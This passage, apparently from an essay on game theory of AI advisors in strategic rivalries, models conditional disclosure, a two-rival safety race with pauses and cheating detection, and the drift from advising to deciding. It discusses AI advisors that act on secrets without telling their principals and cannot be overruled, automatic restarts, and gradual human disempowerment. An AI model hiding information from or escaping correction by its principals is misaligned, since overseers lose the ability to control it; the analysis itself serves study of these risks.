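| B admits inspectors, gets the smallest share it would accept, and A attacks the weak point | 0.35, plus what the attack gains | 0.35 |
| B reveals everything after A has bound itself to offer 0.75 and not attack | 0.25 | 0.75 |

B prefers war to unconditional inspections. The outcome in the third row is better for both sides than war, but it requires B to reveal its secrets only if A has already bound itself.

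DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with devices, such as computer programs, that act for the players and can examine each other. Each device reveals its owner's secrets only to devices that will keep the bargain, and punishes the others without revealing anything to them. They prove that such devices can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes, where no player could do better without another doing worse, but the devices could also produce an inefficient one.

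No current system can make commitments this firm. The usual obstacle, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes it, is that people cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. An AI advisor might delete what it learned, but a president who had read its report could not forget it. For conditional disclosure to work, the advisor would have to see the secret and act on it without telling its principal, and the principal would have to be unable to overrule it.

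### Two close rivals

The order in which advisors report truths can matter as much as the truths themselves. For example, suppose two security seekers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, A and B, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2. At first, each fears that the other would ruin it after winning, so enmity is 1. The payoff is 1 for a safe win and 0 for a disaster.

| What both sides have learned from their advisors | Best level of safety for A | Chance of disaster |
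|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | 0.75 | 25% |
| The gap is 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Also, neither side would ruin the other | 0.4 | 60% |
| Also, a disaster would be twice as bad as they thought | 0.8 | 20% |
| Also, each would soon see whether the other had stopped | Pause | None while both pause |

Each advisor has a reason to report the gap. If only B's advisor reported it, B could cut its safety to just under 0.65 and beat an unsuspecting A, raising B's payoff from 0 to 0.65. If only A's advisor reported it, A could take slightly more care than before and still win. But when both advisors report the gap and both sides know it, A's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.1 and B still gets nothing.

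Next the advisors establish that both sides are benign, which lowers enmity to 0.25 and lets A be four times as careful. If the advisors had reported this but not the gap, both sides would have taken full precautions and there would have been no risk. Reporting the gap, which was easier to establish, has therefore undone much of the benefit of learning that both sides are benign.

News about the hazard works in a similar way. Enmity is the harm of a rival's victory relative to the harm of a disaster, so if a disaster is twice as bad, enmity halves to 0.125.

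Finally, suppose the rivals can pause until the technology is safe and then finish in the same order. A would get 1 and B 0.875, compared with 0.8 and 0.7 if they raced. B might still cheat by working during the pause. If a month's work adds 0.05 to its capability and A notices after one month, B will have halved the gap. The renewed race would then be so dangerous that B would get only 0.35. B gains by cheating only if it can hide its work for a little over four months. If A can detect cheating sooner than that, its advisor can recommend stopping first, because B does better by stopping too.

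A pause is much easier to police if it protects the leader's place. If chance decided who finished first after the pause, A would expect only 0.94 and could gain by working in secret for as little as ten days. B can accept a pause that protects the leader here because it does not fear A, whereas Germany's leaders feared Britain when Churchill proposed a naval holiday.

The rivals may not need to know each other's intentions. If the advisors reported the gap and the hazard but never established that either side was benign, enmity would be 0.5. B would get 0.1 from racing and 0.5 from a pause. It could gain by cheating only if it hid the cheating for seven months, and it would need a bigger lead to win safely. In this example, truths about hazard and conduct can achieve most of what a truth about intentions would, and they are probably easier to get.

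The capabilities, payoffs and speeds are invented, and the model leaves out luck, which could have made the small gap less dangerous.

### From advising to deciding

Quick detection is useful only if the response is also quick. If A could gain by cheating for ten days, a government in B's place that took two weeks to decide on a response would act too late, even if its advisor noticed the cheating at once. That government would have a reason to let the advisor restart the programme automatically. Conditional disclosure also pushes principals to give up control, since it requires a machine that they cannot overrule.

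Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that competition will lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This could happen without any AI seeking power. They argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. Even with loyal advisors, as assumed here, each principal might give up control because its rival had done so or soon would.

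*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar prediction about people who refuse to let AI guide their decisions, and describes the loss of control as a series of small steps that each seem sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first in teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later through AI acting alone. Intelligence agencies seem to be at the earlier stage. The CIA's virtual leaders answer analysts' questions and do not make decisions, but there is already pressure to move faster. Director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and that "we have to move fast" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

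Rivals might try together to limit the autonomy of their military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country could insist that its adversaries keep people in control of these systems, because fully autonomous ones might be more dangerous than a hostile general. Each country would then need to know whether its rivals' officers were making decisions or only approving a machine's recommendations. That could be harder for an outsider to check than whether a data centre was running, because an officer would sign the order either way.
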